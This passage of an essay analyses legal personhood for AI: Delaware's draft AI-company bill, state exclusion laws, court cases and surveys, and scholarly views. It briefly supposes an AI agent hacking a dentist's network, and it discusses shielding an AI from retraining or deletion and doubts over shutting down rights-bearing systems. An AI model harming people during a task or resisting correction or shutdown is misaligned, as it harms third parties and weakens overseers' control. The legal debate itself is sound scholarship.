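But the draft also requires the member to keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and lets the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. After the error, the AIC owes $500,000, so it needs assets of more than $600,000. Read literally, the draft would make the software company add over $300,000, which is enough to pay the client in full. That would leave the company little of its protection, and it conflicts with another provision, which says a member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or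 otherwise". If legislators didn't resolve the conflict, a court would have to.

Supporters say the AIC would make AI agents more accountable. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe it as a "defined target" for responsibility and damages. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the bill, told its members that nobody is clearly accountable when an agent's transaction goes wrong. That overstates the problem, because the law already attributes an agent's actions to its owner. An AIC would put a company with limited funds between the owner and the victim. The argument is stronger when the owner is anonymous or abroad, but such an owner has little reason to apply to a state committee.

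### Who gains, and where the bill stands

Norm Ai sells AI systems for legal and compliance work, and it leads the partnership that is developing the framework for industry. The *Fortune* article ends with an invitation to other companies to join in. If AICs became common, a firm that had helped design their rules would be well placed to sell them services.

The state has an interest too. As Spotlight Delaware reports, company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit". Under the draft, whoever holds Patibanda-Sanchez's office would chair the committee that admits applicants, appoint two of its ten voting members, set the minimum capital and run the trial from day to day. Applicants could not ask a court to review the committee's decisions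 under the state's administrative law, and Quinn notes that many of the records would be exempt from public disclosure. These arrangements would make it hard for outsiders to find out whether the trial had gone well, though they do not make the plan a bad one.

The bill was still a draft on 19 November 2026. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it needs three-fifths of each house because it imposes a tax. It would expire 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extended it. In October, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on such state projects. *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026) identifies the Democrat Robert Garcia as the committee's incoming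 chair.

### A company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software could control a company without any new statute. A founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC) as its only member, funds it, and adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever the software decides. The founder then resigns. Under the uniform LLC act that many states have adopted, a company with no members dissolves after 90 days, but Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement could override. The software would still not be a legal person, but the company would go on owning property and signing contracts as the software directed, with no human owner to overrule it.

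Other lawyers have doubted that courts would accept this, because legislators wrote these statutes for companies that have members. Delaware officials were also unsure how much existing law allowed. Government Technology reported that Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Bayern's method avoids that difficulty, since a human starts the company and then leaves.

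The Delaware bill would give an AI agent less independence than Bayern's company would. An AIC with no member dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot change this. A member that goes bankrupt automatically stops being the member, so even a profitable, well-run AIC would have to close unless someone else had taken over. The member can also dissolve the AIC at any time. One AIC cannot be the member of another, which rules out a chain of companies that own each other with no human at the end.

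The wording may allow an AIC and an ordinary Delaware LLC to own each other, with no human owning either. An AIC's member can be such an LLC, and nothing expressly stops the AIC from buying it. Officials could probably end the arrangement, since they may order an AIC to be dissolved if they reasonably believe that its member is acting against public policy.

### The exclusion laws

Four states have ruled out personhood for AI, and legislators in Ohio and Oklahoma have proposed to.

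| State | What the text does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI "shall not be granted personhood"; nor shall animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements". | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Excludes the same things from the general definition of "person" in the state's code. | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies with rule-making or judicial powers to grant AI legal personhood or recognise it. | Law since May 2024 |
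| Tennessee | As introduced in 2025, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the code's definition of "person". | Law |
| Ohio, House Bill 469 | Declares AI systems "nonsentient" and bars them from personhood, marriage, owning property and managing companies. | Introduced in 2025; not law |
| Oklahoma, House Bill 3546 | Bars legal personhood for AI systems and algorithms. | Introduced in 2026; not law |

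These texts differ in whom they bind. North Dakota's definition governs statutes that use the word "person", but it does not expressly address what judges may do when they develop the common law, which is what the Nonhuman Rights Project asked New York's judges to do for Tommy. The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) does restrict judges, because it applies to any "governmental entity", a term whose definition begins with "a court". A Utah judge who became convinced that an AI agent deserved to be a legal person would have no power under state law to treat it as one. The definition also includes the legislature, but this has little effect because a later legislature can repeal the law.

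Utah's law defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual, or of a person other than an individual. The inclusion of persons other than individuals prevents a court from treating an AI system like a corporation. A court also cannot make the system itself liable for damage, because the definition covers obligations as well as rights.

The definition is less clear about a single right. If Utah later passed a law that only allowed AI agents to own money, a lawyer could argue that it granted just one right, not "the" rights and obligations of a person. The two laws would conflict under the Orthodox View of personhood, but perhaps not under Kurki's Bundle Theory.

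The sponsors of these laws seem to have been thinking mainly of cases like the Whanganui River and to have added AI because it was convenient, with little interest in assessing AI itself. Utah's list also includes land, bodies of water, plants, weather and "astronomical objects", and the bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, introduced it while campaigners were seeking legal rights for the Great Salt Lake. The Idaho and North Dakota laws likewise cover nature and AI in the same sentence.

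The Ohio and Oklahoma bills are mainly about AI. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced the Ohio bill, said he wanted to stop increasingly humanlike systems from acquiring human legal roles, such as a spouse's power to make medical or financial decisions. Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, compared AI to a hammer, a man-made tool that should have no rights. But a corporation is also a man-made tool, and it has many rights because people find them useful. Maynard's comparison is a reply to the claim that AI systems deserve rights for their own sake, but not to Salib and Goldstein's argument that giving AI systems economic rights could make humans safer.

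A better reason to deny AI systems legal personhood is that doing so keeps humans responsible. Ohio's bill would make owners and users liable for the harm their systems cause, and would let courts hold the people behind a deliberately underfunded company liable too. Delaware's plan is nearly the opposite. But a legislature could keep humans responsible without denying personhood, by letting an agent own money and still holding its owner liable for everything it did.

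Ohio's bill would also declare that no AI system may be considered to have consciousness or self-awareness. Opponents can fairly reply that legislators cannot know this about every future system, and that passing a law cannot make it true. The declaration would work like Delaware's presumption of intent, because a court could draw a conclusion about the system's mind without examining the system. The declaration and the presumption are compatible, since a company can have legal intent without being conscious. But the declaration fits poorly with the procedural claim, because Ohio's legislators would have no reason to rule out sentience if it could never affect an AI system's legal treatment.

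### Challenging a declaration of non-personhood

Suppose an AI agent in Utah wants to argue that the exclusion law violates the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, under which no state may take "life, liberty, or property" from any person without due process. It would have to bring the case as a legal person, the status that the law denies it. This is the catch-22 that Alexander described.

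Courts can avoid circular reasoning of this kind. A person under guardianship usually cannot sue alone, yet states let such people ask a judge to end the guardianship, because otherwise nobody could correct a mistaken order. Similarly, a federal court always has the power to decide whether it has jurisdiction, even if it finds that it has none. And a state law cannot control the meaning of "person" in the US Constitution, where the word already covers corporations for some purposes. A judge could therefore assume that the agent was a party for long enough to hear arguments on whether it was one, though the agent would probably still lose.

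Some slave states let people held in slavery ask a court to decide whether they were free. The parallel with AI systems is only procedural, because enslaved people were human beings whom the law wrongly treated as property, and nobody has established that software suffers any comparable wrong. Under a Missouri statute of 1824, a person held in slavery could ask a court for permission to sue for freedom as a poor person. The court could assign a lawyer, and could order the supposed owner not to punish the petitioner for suing or take them out of the court's reach. The plaintiff then sued for assault and false imprisonment, claiming to be a free person whom the defendant was unlawfully holding. If the defendant answered that the plaintiff was a slave, the jury had to decide whether that was true. Historians have found the records of around 300 such cases in St. Louis alone.

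Dred and Harriet Scott each sued for freedom in Missouri in 1846, arguing that they had lived in places where slavery was illegal. Missouri courts had freed people for that reason since 1824, and in 1850 a jury found for Dred Scott. Two years later, the state's supreme court abandoned its own precedents and reversed the verdict. Scott then sued in federal court, which could hear the case only if he and the defendant, who lived in New York, were citizens of different states. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), Chief Justice Taney held that no Black person descended from slaves, whether free or enslaved, could be a citizen under the Constitution. Scott therefore had no right to sue in federal court.

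Justice Curtis, dissenting, pointed out that free Black men could vote in five states when the Constitution was ratified, so they had been among the citizens who adopted it. He also objected that the majority, having decided that the court had no jurisdiction, went on to rule that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. The Fourteenth Amendment overturned the ruling on citizenship in 1868.

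*Dred Scott* shows why procedural rulings should not be taken at face value. The Court expressed a moral judgement about race as a rule about who could use the federal courts. Scott's abilities were irrelevant, and so was the ordinary purpose of the jurisdictional rule, which is to give people from different states a neutral court.

The Missouri statute shows that a legislature can let someone sue over the single question of their own status and protect them while the case goes on. A state could do the same for AI systems by letting a court appoint a lawyer and forbid the developer to retrain or delete the system during the case. But the Scotts could point to a rule under which they should have won. In Utah, an AI system's lawyer would have no such rule under state law, because the state's statute treats every AI system as a non-person.

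Others could challenge an exclusion law without that difficulty. A business that lost a contract because a Utah court would not recognise its AI-run company would be a legal person with a financial injury. But it would argue for its own interests, which might be quite different from the agent's.

### A Delaware company in an exclusion state

Suppose Delaware passes its bill and the bookkeeping AIC takes on an importer in Salt Lake City as a client. Whether Utah must recognise the AIC depends first on whether an AIC is "artificial intelligence", a term Utah's law does not define. One could argue that an AIC is an AI system with the legal form of a company, and that the ban on recognising personhood exists for exactly this situation, where another state has already granted it.

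The narrower reading seems better. The AIC is a company with an owner, the agent is its replaceable manager, and only the owner can sue in its name. The strongest evidence against this reading is that in Delaware's own draft, "person" includes an AI agent when it refers to the manager. A Utah judge could conclude that recognising the company means recognising a small amount of personhood in the software.

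If Utah's law did cover AICs, the US Constitution would still limit it. States must enforce each other's court judgments, even on claims their own courts would have rejected. In *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), the Supreme Court made Mississippi honour a Missouri judgment for a gambling debt that was illegal in Mississippi. The Delaware draft treats customers who deal with an AIC after receiving the required warnings as having agreed to settle disputes in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The AIC's owner could win the $9,000 in Delaware and take the judgment to Utah, whose courts would probably have to enforce it.

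Utah would have more freedom if no court had yet ruled. Under *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), a company created in one state needs another state's consent to operate there. Courts presume that consent unless local policy is against it, and an exclusion law could be such a policy. But the Supreme Court held in *Allenberg Cotton Co. v. Pittman* (1974) that Mississippi could not bar an out-of-state cotton merchant from enforcing an interstate contract in its courts merely because the merchant had not registered there. In a federal court in Utah, the outcome could depend largely on whether the judge classed the AIC as a corporation, since under Rule 17(b) Delaware law would then determine its capacity instead of Utah law.

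Ohio's bill would create a more direct conflict because it would bar AI systems from managing companies. Courts usually let the state that created a company decide who runs it. An Ohio judge might therefore accept that the AIC existed and then have to decide whether a contract that its manager signed was binding.

Refusing to recognise an AIC would hurt its owner more than its agent. Suppose the agent breaks into the network of a Utah dentist who has never dealt with the AIC or agreed to Delaware law. If Utah recognises the AIC and its liability rules, the dentist may be able to collect only what the AIC has. If Utah does not, the dentist can pursue the software company that owns the AIC directly, arguing that the agent was simply its tool. The agent would be no worse off, since it owned nothing in either state.

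## What decides legal status in practice

Exclusion laws are recent, but American judges have long been deciding which organisations count as legal persons. In *Artificially Intelligent Persons* (2021), the legal scholar Nadia Banteka examined 53 of these decisions, going back to 1809, to find out what the judges relied on. If the procedural claim is right, their reasons should mostly concern powers such as suing. Rival explanations predict that judges would look instead at an entity's intelligence, sentience or usefulness to society, or at the plain words of a statute.

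Banteka searched for cases that used the phrase "legal person" alongside references to companies and other artificial entities, and then for "juridical person" and "juridical entities", until she stopped finding new cases. She labelled each reason a court gave for treating, or refusing to treat, an entity as a legal person. Merging overlapping labels left 32, including the right to own property, legal accountability, perpetual existence and being made up of individuals.

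The reason courts gave most often, in 47% of the cases, was that a statute made the entity a person. In 40%, they cited its right to sue and be sued. In 15%, they found personhood implied by a statute that did not mention the entity. Courts gave more than one reason in many cases, so the percentages overlap.

| Court | Cases | Personhood based on a statute | Right to sue and be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
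| US Supreme Court | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| Federal appeals courts | 8 | 50% | 25% |
| Federal trial courts | 14 | 36% | 50% |
| State supreme courts | 9 | 33% | 33% |
| Lower state courts | 12 | 67% | 33% |

Scholars who write about AI personhood usually discuss autonomy, intelligence and awareness. Banteka found that the court decisions almost never mentioned them. Autonomy came up in one decision (2%), where the court counted the entity's lack of it against the entity. For an organisation, lacking autonomy presumably meant that another body controlled it.

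The figures support statutory text more than the other explanations. The 40% for the right to sue is weaker evidence for the procedural claim than it appears because, as Banteka points out, this reason is often circular. Companies can sue because they are legal persons, so a judge who treats the ability to sue as proof of personhood is assuming the conclusion. But the reasoning is not always circular. In *United Mine Workers v. Coronado Coal Co.* (1922), the US Supreme Court let a company sue a trade union that had never incorporated, without first settling what kind of entity a union was. Chief Justice Taft noted that many statutes already recognised unions, and argued that a body with 450,000 members and large funds should not escape liability for the damage it did.

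Banteka concludes that the case law does not support personhood for AI systems and prevents courts from granting it, and that legislators should hesitate too. She stresses that a company consists of humans, who are the real source of its actions, whereas an AI system has no members. But being made up of individuals was not among the three most common reasons judges gave, so it can have appeared in no more than about 15% of the cases. Her conclusion about courts is sound as long as no statute makes AI systems persons. Her warning to legislators does not follow, because if personhood usually comes from statutes, judges' past reasons do not bind legislators.

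The study also leaves out the cases that would best test the procedural claim. Banteka excluded cases about fetuses and abortion because those courts used different factors, and a search for artificial entities would not find cases about animals. Judges are most likely to discuss feelings in those disputes, as New York's judges did in the case of Happy the elephant. A court deciding whether a railway company is a person has no reason to mention suffering, because nobody thinks a company can suffer. The lack of discussion of sentience in these 53 cases is therefore weak evidence of what a judge would do with an AI system that seemed to be in pain.

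Counting reasons also doesn't show which of them decided a case, and the groups of cases are so small that one decision can change a percentage by 7 to 13 points. At least one figure looks wrong, since Banteka writes that a quarter of the federal appeals cases compared the entity to a natural person, but her breakdown of those eight cases doesn't include that reason.

### What the public and law professors think

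If status mostly comes from statutes, it matters what voters would accept. Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,061 American adults recruited online to match the US population. They told respondents to assume that AI capable of feeling pleasure and pain existed, so that doubts about whether machines can feel would not affect the answers. They asked which groups include at least some "persons" whose interests the law should protect, and which groups should be able to sue in at least some cases.

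Martínez and Tobia (2023), in *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?*, asked American law professors almost the same question about persons. About 500 took part in that part of the survey. The question referred to "artificially intelligent beings" and did not mention feelings.

| Group | Public: includes some persons | Public: should be able to sue | Law professors: includes some persons |
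|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the country | 90.7% | 90.6% | 99.4% |
| Unions | 74.6% | 82.2% | 51.9% |
| Corporations | 54.0% | 66.7% | 40.3% |
| The environment | 54.0% | 60.5% | Not asked |
| Nonhuman animals | 48.1% | 47.7% | 30.5% |
| AI (sentient, in the public survey) | 33.4% | 34.9% | 6.5% |

Sentient AI came last with the public on both questions. Martínez and Winter infer that ordinary people do not think the capacity to feel is enough for legal status. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found similar support in a later national survey, with 38% in favour of legal rights for sentient AI in 2023. But Martínez and Winter did not ask about AI that cannot feel, so their results do not show how much difference sentience makes. They cite other research in which people gave more moral consideration to AI described as able to feel.

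On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated the legal protection that corporations should have at 48 and that for sentient AI at 50. Yet nearly twice as many would let corporations sue as would let sentient AI do so. People evidently do not base access to the courts on how much protection an entity deserves, which is what one would expect if they judge access partly by its usefulness. Similarly, liberals were more likely than conservatives to call some sentient AI a person, but the two groups did not differ significantly on whether it should be able to sue.

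More than half of the professors said that corporations do not include any persons, although American law has treated corporations as legal persons for generations. They must therefore have been answering a question about who ought to count as a person, so their 6.5% does not forecast what courts will do.

Martínez and Winter also surveyed 516 legal academics, mostly professors, at universities in the English-speaking world. Just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for giving sentient AI standing. According to a summary by Harris, more than half saw some basis for lawsuits by people who will live over a century from now. Such claims have hardly ever succeeded, so academics seem to be generous about what a court could do. All these surveys were done before AI agents were common, and opinions may have shifted since.

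### An AI trustee

The opinions in these surveys concern AI in general, but a court or legislature would face a request for a specific power. Solum (1992) imagined two such requests in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, hoping that a legal setting would show which of the philosophers' arguments about machine intelligence made a practical difference.

One request is for an AI system to become a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. In Solum's story, a human trustee takes a program's investment advice, relies on it more and more, and ends up signing whatever it recommends. Eventually someone setting up a new trust names the program itself as trustee, which saves a human trustee's fees and removes the temptation to embezzle.

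One objection is that a program with no money cannot compensate anyone for its mistakes. Solum answered that it could be insured. He gave more weight to the objection that a program might lack judgement. Markets can change in ways nobody foresaw when the trust began, a beneficiary may plead for an early payment, or somebody may sue. A program that could not handle such events might still run a simple trust if a human were available to make the difficult decisions. Both objections concern the program's ability to do the job, so neither requires deciding whether it feels anything.

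That makes sentience irrelevant to the trustee but leaves intelligence important, which is a problem for the procedural claim. Developments since 1992 support the claim better. When Solum wrote, automatic spelling and grammar checks still seemed remarkable, and he thought no existing program justified serious judicial inquiry. Models can now pass bar exams and could probably handle most of a trustee's paperwork, yet American law still expects a trustee to be a person who can hold property. But most of this improvement came in the last few years, and legislatures are slow, so the evidence could look different in a decade.

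In Solum's other scenario, an AI claims constitutional rights, such as the Thirteenth Amendment's protection against involuntary servitude, and being good at a job is not enough to justify the claim. Opponents can argue that the Constitution protects only humans, that the machine lacks a soul, consciousness or free will, or that whoever makes a thing may own it. Solum doubted that anyone could settle these arguments in the abstract. He thought there would be very good reason to treat an AI as a person if it behaved in the right ways and cognitive science showed that the processes behind its behaviour were relatively similar to those of a human mind.

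A judge who adopted this standard would have to examine the system's internal processes, which the trustee case did not require. The same system could therefore qualify as a trustee but not for constitutional rights. Today's language models would be hard to classify because their conversation is very humanlike, but people disagree about whether their internal processes resemble ours.

### Requiring consciousness

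In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, set a stricter condition for humanlike rights. They argue that an AI would need a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes good and bad experiences, because rights and duties belong to somebody in particular. When a court sends a thief to prison, for example, the person in the cell is the one who stole. If an AI's experiences came in brief, disconnected flashes, there might be suffering but no lasting individual to own a house or serve a sentence.

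Hoel and Aguirre think current systems are unlikely to be conscious, given their network architecture. Even if these systems were conscious, the two argue, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because the most advanced systems increasingly work as swarms. Unlike the sponsors of the exclusion laws, Hoel and Aguirre do not rule out personhood for every future machine. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, calls it inappropriate to reject AI personhood merely because the system is made of silicon.

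Hoel and Aguirre's condition does not describe existing law well. Nancy Cruzan remained a legal person in a persistent vegetative state, and New York's highest court accepted that animals can feel but still ruled against Happy the elephant. Hoel and Aguirre could reply that Cruzan had been a lasting conscious individual before her accident. But a baby born without the capacity for consciousness is also a legal person, so being human makes the difference. Their argument is more persuasive as an explanation of why human rights are worth having, and therefore of what a legislature should ask before extending them.

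A court that had to apply the condition would struggle with the evidence. Naaman and Pasquale (2026) point out in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* that an empirical test cannot by itself determine whether the quality it measures is consciousness, because somebody has to interpret the result. Courts already interpret evidence about human minds, for example when they decide what a defendant intended, but in those cases everyone agrees that there is a mind to interpret.

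If experts disagreed about whether an AI system was conscious, the side with the burden of proof would probably lose, whether that was the system trying to prove it was conscious or the developer trying to prove it was not. A legislature could therefore make sentience the official test for legal status and still settle most cases in advance by choosing which side bears the burden. Procedure would then decide most lawsuits, though the legislature's attitude to sentience would have determined that choice.

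Hoel and Aguirre also oppose giving AI systems the kind of status that companies have. They fear that granting almost any right would gradually lead to a "rights monster" that leaves humans powerless. The name recalls the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets so much pleasure from everything that a society trying to maximise happiness would have to give it all its resources.

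The draft of the Delaware plan leaves the power to sue for the company, and to dissolve it, with the owner. The claim that the plan would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation is therefore overstated. It is still reasonable to worry that judges might expand a modest legal status that a legislature grants to AI systems. Corporations began with limited powers, and American courts have since extended constitutional rights to them, including a right to spend money on election campaigns.

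Their recommendations include human control over AI systems, registration, and decisions that people can read in court. They also want developers to choose designs with very little capacity for consciousness, which is the only recommendation that depends on a theory of consciousness. The others are the sort of conditions to expect if the procedural claim is right.

### Two kinds of legal person

Alexander and colleagues draw a similar line between company-like and human personhood but are more open to placing some future AI systems in the human category. The law creates a company when somebody files the right documents, but it recognises a personhood that humans already have. A baby whose parents never register the birth is still a person, but may have trouble proving it. Alexander and colleagues call the recognised kind "legal identity", a term from the United Nations, whose members aim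 to provide it for everyone.

They insist that the two kinds do not overlap, even for a river, which might seem to fall between them. In their analysis, the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. A parliament could abolish that organisation without abolishing the river. The choice between the two kinds would matter a great deal for an AI system, because a legislature can change or remove the rights of a company-like person when they become inconvenient. Legal identity brings rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery, which are supposed to be beyond a legislature's reach.

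Alexander and colleagues choose between these options by asking which would keep the law coherent, meaning free of contradictions and arbitrary exceptions. They think treating AI systems as objects works for now, but could become strained if people wanted to marry their companion robots, leave them an inheritance or set them free, because people can't do these things with an object. They tentatively prefer legal identity for some advanced systems.

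Every American state lets people leave money in trust for the care of a pet, and pets are still property. Ohio's bill would forbid marriage to an AI system, which involves no contradiction either. If people became strongly attached to their robots, the law would come under political pressure to change, and a legislature could coherently respond by granting rights or by refusing them.

Critics of AI rights, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worry that a system with a right to exist could not be shut down when it became dangerous. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that American courts already balance basic rights against public safety. They think the law would permit suspending a system reversibly, with its weights and current state saved, in almost every situation that matters for safety, but that permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

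If they are right, even the strongest legal status would leave the important questions to procedural rules, including who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and how soon a judge must review it. A suspended system could not attend its own hearing, so it would need a representative. Without a time limit, the suspension could last forever and amount to deletion.

### Status because it is useful

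Companies became legal persons for practical reasons, not because anyone believed they had inner lives. In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert (2025) traces legal personhood from Roman towns and religious bodies through guilds, trusts and corporations to the Whanganui River, and argues that lawmakers have used it to solve practical problems of government. For example, an institution that is a legal person can still own land and owe debts after all its original members have died. Pope Innocent IV is traditionally credited with describing monasteries as fictional persons in about 1250. Hoel and Aguirre mention that he also said a monastery's rights differed in kind from a human's because a monastery has no soul.

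This explanation fits Banteka's findings. Owning property, making contracts and existing for ever make an organisation useful, and legislators normally write statutes for a purpose. Chesterman would call these instrumental reasons.

Usefulness does not automatically lead to legal status. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", which could be responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter calling legal personhood for robots inappropriate under any model. The EU never created the status and instead regulated the companies that make and use AI. In 2025 the Commission withdrew even a proposed directive on liability for AI.

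The disagreement was largely about who would benefit. Chesterman argues that a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to humans, while an electronic person could shield humans from responsibility. If a car were liable for its own crashes, the manufacturer might benefit, but the people it hit would not. Baeyaert proposes limited recognition for AI in particular contexts, with humans always bearing final liability.

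Law professor Rhee's *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2025) suggests that letting AI systems manage firms as legal persons would be desirable only if they created more value that way than as tools. A business can already use software to negotiate, order supplies and keep accounts without making it a person. If greater intelligence makes an AI agent more useful, it also makes the agent more useful as property, so on this view it is not an argument for personhood unless ownership itself limits the agent's usefulness.

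Roman law provides an ugly example of using people's work without granting them legal status. It treated enslaved people as things, but let them trade with a fund called a *peculium*, which belonged to the master. Some ran substantial businesses, and the master's liability for their debts was generally limited to the value of the fund. Chesterman notes that several modern scholars have suggested the *peculium* as a model for AI. It would solve a commercial problem, as it did in Rome, without granting AI systems legal status.

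Usefulness cannot explain the legal status of humans, since the law recognises newborns as persons regardless of what they contribute. Chesterman's inherent reasons, which concern moral worth, explain it better, but the law does not assess each individual's moral worth. Modern legal systems recognise all humans as persons, and legislators decide the status of everything else according to what they find useful or worth protecting. An AI system's intelligence or sentience could influence their decision, as could a campaign by its manufacturer.

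### Wives who could not sue alone

For centuries the law did not give all adult humans the same access to court either. Under coverture, a doctrine of English common law that the American colonies inherited, a married woman could not normally sue by herself. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1765 that marriage suspended a woman's "legal existence". If somebody injured her, she needed her husband's agreement to sue, and the case had to be in both their names. Anyone who sued her had to make him a defendant too.

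Unmarried women and widows could sue alone. A shopkeeper who took a customer to court over an unpaid bill in May could lose the power to sue alone by marrying in June, and regain it when her husband died. This is a clear case of capacity following status, because she knew as much about her business after the wedding as before.

These restrictions reflected the husband's authority over the household, although Blackstone defended them as mostly for the wife's protection. If women had needed protection from their own poor judgement, single women would have needed it more, since they had no husband to advise them. Blackstone also wrote that a wife whose husband had been banished could sue and be sued as if she were single, because it would be "most unreasonable" to leave her with no remedy. Judges could evidently adjust the rule when it left nobody to bring a case, and they did so without examining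 the wife's abilities.

Coverture supports the claim that procedural rules, rather than intelligence, decide legal status, but it also shows a weakness in that claim. A rule of capacity controlled what a wife could do in court, but that rule rested on a belief about the proper place of women, just as the ruling against Dred Scott rested on a belief about race.

Legislatures abolished coverture gradually, and not always for noble reasons. Mississippi passed an early married women's property act in 1839, during a financial crisis, and one effect was to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Much of the act dealt with enslaved people, whom it allowed wives to own. New York's act of 1860 went further by letting a married woman sue in her own name over her property and over injuries to her person or character. By then campaigners were arguing that wives were their husbands' equals.

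The history of married women's property rights, like that of the freedom suits, offers only a procedural parallel with AI systems, but it is a useful guide to how legislatures behave. Mississippi gave wives some of the powers of owners two decades before New York let them sue broadly, without accepting that they were equal to men. A state could similarly let AI agents own money or bring claims because the agents' customers and creditors found it convenient, even if most of its legislators believed that the agents felt nothing.
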